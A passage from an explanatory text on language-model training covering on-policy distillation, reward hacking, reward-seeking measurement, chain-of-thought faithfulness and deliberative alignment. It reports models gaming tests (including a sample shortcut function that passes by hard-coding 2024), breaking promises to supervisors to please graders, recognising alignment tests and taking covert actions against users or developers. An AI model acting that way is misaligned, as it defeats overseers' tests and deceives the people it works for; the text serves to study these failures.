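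The sums run over a batch of the student's rollouts and the $N$ tokens it wrote in them, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$.

Suppose that, at some point in a solution, the student gives "so" a probability of 0.9 and "check" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The KL at this position is 0.55. A gradient step raises the score of "check" by 0.23 times the step size and lowers that of "so" by the same amount. The student gets this correction whichever word it wrote and whether or not its final answer was right.

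The method lies between SFT and RL:

| Method | Who writes the text | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | Teacher | The token the teacher wrote at each position |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities at each position |
| RL with an outcome reward | Student | One reward for the whole rollout |

The student trains on the situations it gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes, as in RL. It also gets a target at every token, as in SFT, and this largely removes the problem of working out how much each action contributed to the outcome. The gradient of the loss is a policy gradient in which each possible next token $v$ has its own reward, $\log\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)/\pi_\theta(v)\big)$. In the example, that reward is +1.79 for "check" and −0.81 for "so".

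But on-policy distillation needs a teacher that is already good at the task. The loss reaches zero when the student matches the teacher, so it doesn't reward the student for doing better. The teacher's feedback may also be poor when the student reaches a situation the teacher would never have got into.

### Merging specialists into one model

In 2026, on-policy distillation became a way to combine several RL-trained models. Developers train specialists from a common starting point, each with its own SFT and RL, then use them as teachers for one student. Lambert traces this method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra later used it.

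Training specialists separately lets developers tune and test each one without disturbing the others. But tasks within one specialist can still affect each other, as Reflection AI found when training its specialist for conversation and safety. Some of the tasks involved a simulated customer who left out important details, so the model had to ask for them. The model then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection AI added penalties to stop it.

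Beam has two teachers, this conversation specialist and the agent from the four-week RL run. The student answers prompts of every kind, and for each rollout the training program picks one teacher at random, with odds that depend on the type of task. For example, a task might use the agent's probabilities for about 70% of the student's attempts and the conversation specialist's for the rest. This moves the student towards a blend of the two teachers on tasks where both are useful, and towards a single teacher on other tasks.

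Sending the teachers' probabilities to the training program takes a lot of data, because Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens and each position needs a probability for every one. Reflection instead sent the teacher's internal state at each position and had the training program calculate the probabilities from it, as DeepSeek had done for V4. For a teacher with Beam's internal width of 5,120 numbers, this reduces the data about 30-fold.

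The merging loss contains no reward for completed tasks. The teachers learn their skills through RL, and the student learns them through a different objective, as when Hou and colleagues applied SFT to an RL-trained model's answers.

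## Side effects of rewarding outcomes on alignment

Reflection AI used a grader model to check Beam's software repairs for cheating, because code can pass its tests without fixing the fault. Any outcome reward has this problem, because training reinforces every way of reaching the rewarded result, including ways the developers would have rejected. A model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers and users intend) can therefore get worse while its reward goes up.

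SFT and DPO let developers specify behavior more directly than an outcome reward, which specifies only what counts as success. An SFT example can show the model how to decline a request or admit that it is unsure. However, the model also copies habits that nobody meant to teach. Training on long mathematics solutions, for example, made Ren and colleagues' model comply with more harmful requests. With DPO, developers can rank an answer with the exact fault they want to remove below one without it.

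### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a model has to write a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and the tests check 2023, 2024 and 2025. This function passes all three:

```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year == 2024
```

The shortcut gives the wrong answer for 2028 and every other leap year except 2024, but it earns the same reward as a correct function. If three of eight attempts are correct, two use the shortcut and three fail, GRPO gives each of the five passing attempts an advantage of +0.77 and each failure −1.29. The update therefore makes both the correct solution and the shortcut more likely.

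On harder tasks, a shortcut can score better than honest work. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. A model takes a shortcut in 5% of its attempts and always passes, while its honest attempts pass 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.62, so the shortcut scores 0.38 above average and honest attempts score, on average, 0.02 below it. RL then favors the shortcut, even though it was rare at first. Once half the attempts use the shortcut, the average reward is 0.8 and honest attempts average 0.2 below it.

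Developers can close such loopholes by changing the reward. In the film-quote experiment, Clay and colleagues rewarded any output that contained the line, so they added a length penalty to keep the model from producing long text until the line appeared. They also describe the KL penalty as a guard against reward hacking, but it offers little protection against a shortcut that the model already takes occasionally. If the model goes from taking the shortcut 5% of the time to 100%, and the shortcut answers keep their relative probabilities, the reverse KL is about 3. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value in DeepSeek's Qwen2.5-32B run, the penalty is 0.003, far less than the 0.38 gain in reward.

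### Measuring what a model is trying to satisfy

A model may pass tests because it is trying to give the user a working program or because it is trying to score well. Its answers look the same in both cases as long as the tests reward what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to distinguish the two motives. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which is scoring well through a shortcut. A model can take a shortcut out of habit, without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as its grader rewards good behavior.

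Researchers could state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but capable models often recognize this as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on documents from a fictional world, such as news articles, company style guides and meeting transcripts, all written by a language model. In one version of this world, OpenAI's grader favored list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users favored ordinary loops. About 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, covered each party's preference. The documents described only what each party preferred and never how AI models behaved, so they gave the model no AI behavior to imitate.

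An early version of the method changed only one party's preference, and it failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European Union law required comprehensions, this model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and it began to write comprehensions. The final version sets two parties against each other and trains two copies of the model, with the preferences swapped. For a feature $f$, its opposite $\neg f$, the grader $G$ and another party $D$, the measure is

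$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of answers that have the feature. A positive gap means the grader influences the model's answers more than the other party does. If neither party influences the answers, the gap is close to zero, however often the model produces the feature by default.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

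They then applied it to checkpoints from an RL run of o3 that trained for capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, they measured three style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let the program fail immediately. Later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with another party's, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Their preferences among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

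Another test was about honesty. The model could either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on what the documents had taught it about the grader's preference. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always had the opposite preference to the grader.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
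|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at a rate close to that 87% before it read any documents. It finished the task by default and became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because all the documents made honesty and promises more prominent.

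The late checkpoint often wrote in its chain of thought that it was choosing what the grader rewarded, which supports that interpretation. A competing explanation is that later checkpoints learn the documents' content better and so act on it more. If so, any preference between, for example, users and leadership should also have grown, but those gaps barely changed. This counts against the competing explanation only if the model already had such preferences. The results also come from one RL run and from coding tasks, and the checkpoints had not received the safety training that a released model gets.

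OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities-focused RL, models in some scenarios reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model may also recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, when the intended behavior is to refuse a dangerous one.

Reward-seeking makes alignment harder to test and to train. A reward-seeking model will pass an alignment test if it correctly guesses what the test rewards, so a high score doesn't show how the model will behave when nobody is grading. If developers train against a fault, the model may learn only that this grader penalizes the fault in this setting. Because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can earn the same reward, training may have no basis for favoring either.

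### From hacked tests to other misbehavior

Reward hacking persists in recent models. Højmark and colleagues cite a test in which the evaluation organization METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. The evidence suggests that cheating can spread beyond programming tests, which would make it more damaging.

Højmark and colleagues applied their measure to versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests. Learning that the grader favored something shifted the unmodified model's behavior towards it by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points after the training to cheat. Training on one kind of cheating had made the model much more responsive to graders, including on matters unrelated to cheating.

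In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a model learned to exploit its coding tasks during RL, it also became more likely to behave badly in situations unlike those tasks. Højmark and colleagues explain this as the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Being rewarded for acts it recognized as cheating may also have taught the model that it is the kind of system that cheats.

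The Anthropic study also tested a mitigation called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt states that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model may still learn the exploit, but using it no longer goes against its instructions, so the reward does not reinforce disobedience. Inoculation prompting reduced the spread to other misbehavior. Højmark and colleagues describe it as only a partial remedy, and Dubiński and colleagues (2026) later found that it can still lead to undesirable generalization. The method also leaves the flawed tests in place, so developers who want working code still have to fix them.

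### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

A model could learn a separate trick for each kind of task instead of a general habit of working out what the grader checks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for questions such as which of the two a model learns. A trait is a feature that some of a model's rollouts have and others lack, such as checking a calculation or reasoning about the grader. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, such as the one that made checking spread in the earlier example of 16 answers.

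The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. To see why in a simplified case, suppose each kind of task has its own trick, and the model starts out 100 times as likely to use that trick as to reason about the grader. Both strategies earn full reward, and each update that rewards a strategy makes it 1% more common relative to the alternatives. The model trains for 1,000 updates in total.

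| Kinds of task | Updates that reward each trick | Updates that reward reasoning about the grader | Reasoning about the grader, relative to a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 times as common |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 1.4 times as common |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 77 times as common |

Every update reinforces the general strategy of reasoning about the grader, while each trick is reinforced only by updates from the kind of task it works on. This is true only if reasoning about the grader in programming, for example, makes the model more likely to do so in web research.

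An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking could start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough. The boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating was nearly a straight line when starting probability and variety were both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability required multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

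The same arithmetic would help any strategy that works everywhere, including sincerely trying to do what the user asked. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the graders reward something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of many motives that are good at getting themselves reinforced, with no special reason to expect it over the others, and considers it far from certain that any of them will emerge. Inoculation prompting makes these motives less likely to emerge, because it lets a well-intentioned model earn nearly as much reward as one that cares only about scoring well.

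Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several RL pipelines and models. The o3 results fit the prediction but do not test it, since Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks. Developers train agents such as Beam on a wide range of tasks because variety makes the agents more useful. If the prediction is right, the same variety would also strengthen any flaw their graders have in common.

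### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Developers can read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is trying to satisfy the grader rather than do the task, but this is informative only if the reasoning affects the answer, which outcome rewards do not require. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) devised two measures to test whether RL produces reasoning that the model uses and that a reader can check. Mohammadi and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with DPO had left this question open.

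The first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts off the chain of thought at different points and forces the model to answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from two distributions to their midpoint. Suppose a model would give its answer with probability 0.95 at the start of its reasoning and 0.97 at the end. Its CIR is at most about 0.001, using natural logarithms, because the answer was nearly settled before the reasoning began. If the probability stays at 0.10 for the first half of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.95, the CIR is about 0.22.

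The second measure is sufficiency of reasoning (SR). Yu and colleagues removed the final answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they differ. The test is lenient because GPT-4o mini can sometimes reach the same answer even when steps are missing, so a low score is a clear sign that the reasoning is too vague to follow.

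They used RL to train the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems that a program can check. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On one task, which required applying a series of operations to a matrix, the model's answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a general plan that never worked out the intermediate matrices.

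The model probably did not need to reason on these tasks, and an outcome reward does nothing to keep reasoning accurate or complete when it doesn't contribute to right answers. Yu and colleagues tested whether reasoning was needed by training more models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason scored about 5 percentage points lower on average than the one trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, it scored 18 points higher.

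The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Tasks with higher initial scores on these measures also tended to have higher final scores, with a rank correlation of 0.62 for SR and 0.40 for CIR.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to repair the problem. The first was to do a little SFT before RL. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain the steps as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the model under study on this reasoning, without the answers, then ran RL as before. The figures are approximate values at the end of RL.

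| SFT examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy improved as well, from about 30% without SFT to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The model apparently couldn't find a useful way of reasoning on its own, so RL reinforced shortcuts. After SFT taught it to work through the steps, RL could reinforce that reasoning instead.

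The second repair, which needed no expert reasoning, added CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. It raised both measures, even when only one was in the reward, and left accuracy about the same. It did not improve accuracy on tasks the model could hardly solve, because the extra reward carries no information about how to solve them.

A model can also hack an added reward. It could raise its SR by repeating the question inside its reasoning, which would let the verifier answer without seeing the question separately. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version that also removed paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. In principle, a model could also raise its CIR by holding back an answer it already had, and the stricter version does not address that.

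These were small models tested on puzzles that they could often solve without writing anything down, so the results are not evidence that R1 ignores its reasoning on an olympiad problem, where it needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer. Even when reasoning determines the answer, though, it can leave out part of what influenced the model. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that reads the internal activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

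### Rewarding the behavior itself

RL does not have to reward only outcomes. InstructGPT's reward model scored how people judged an answer, and developers can also reward honesty or compliance with a written policy. OpenAI introduced a prominent example in December 2024, called deliberative alignment, and used it to train its o-series reasoning models. It combines SFT on reasoning about a safety policy with RL:

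1. A model answers prompts with the relevant policy in view and writes reasoning that applies the policy to the request. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples.
2. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and the answers. The model learns to recall the policy and apply it without being shown it.
3. In the RL stage, a judge model with access to the policy scores the answers. The judge does not see the chain of thought, so training doesn't directly reward reasoning that merely looks good.

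OpenAI reported that its models better resisted attempts to obtain harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Much as in Yu and colleagues' first repair, SFT teaches the model a way of reasoning that it would seldom find by itself, and RL makes that reasoning more reliable. The reward now depends on whether the answer follows the policy, so a helpful answer to a dangerous request no longer counts as a success.

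This approach still relies on a grader. In a follow-up study in 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train models not to take covert actions against the wishes of their users or developers. Such actions became much rarer but did not disappear. According to Højmark and colleagues, the training also generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. One would expect this if part of the improvement came from learning what the graders rewarded.

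OpenAI later tried a more general version, using RL on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education to reward traits like truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). The resulting model did better than one trained with the same amount of compute on more than 80% of over 50 independent benchmarks. Rewarding good conduct in some situations improved it in others, so the side effects of RL can also be beneficial.

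It is uncertain how widely this works. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate the result with open models and their own training data, because OpenAI had not released the details of its data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B with GRPO for 100 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 prompts at every step. The model improved on areas left out of training and on alignment benchmarks, and it was harder to prompt into a harmful persona. The same procedure had much weaker effects on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling 2 Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that these newer models had less room to improve and needed better data than the synthetic situations used in training.
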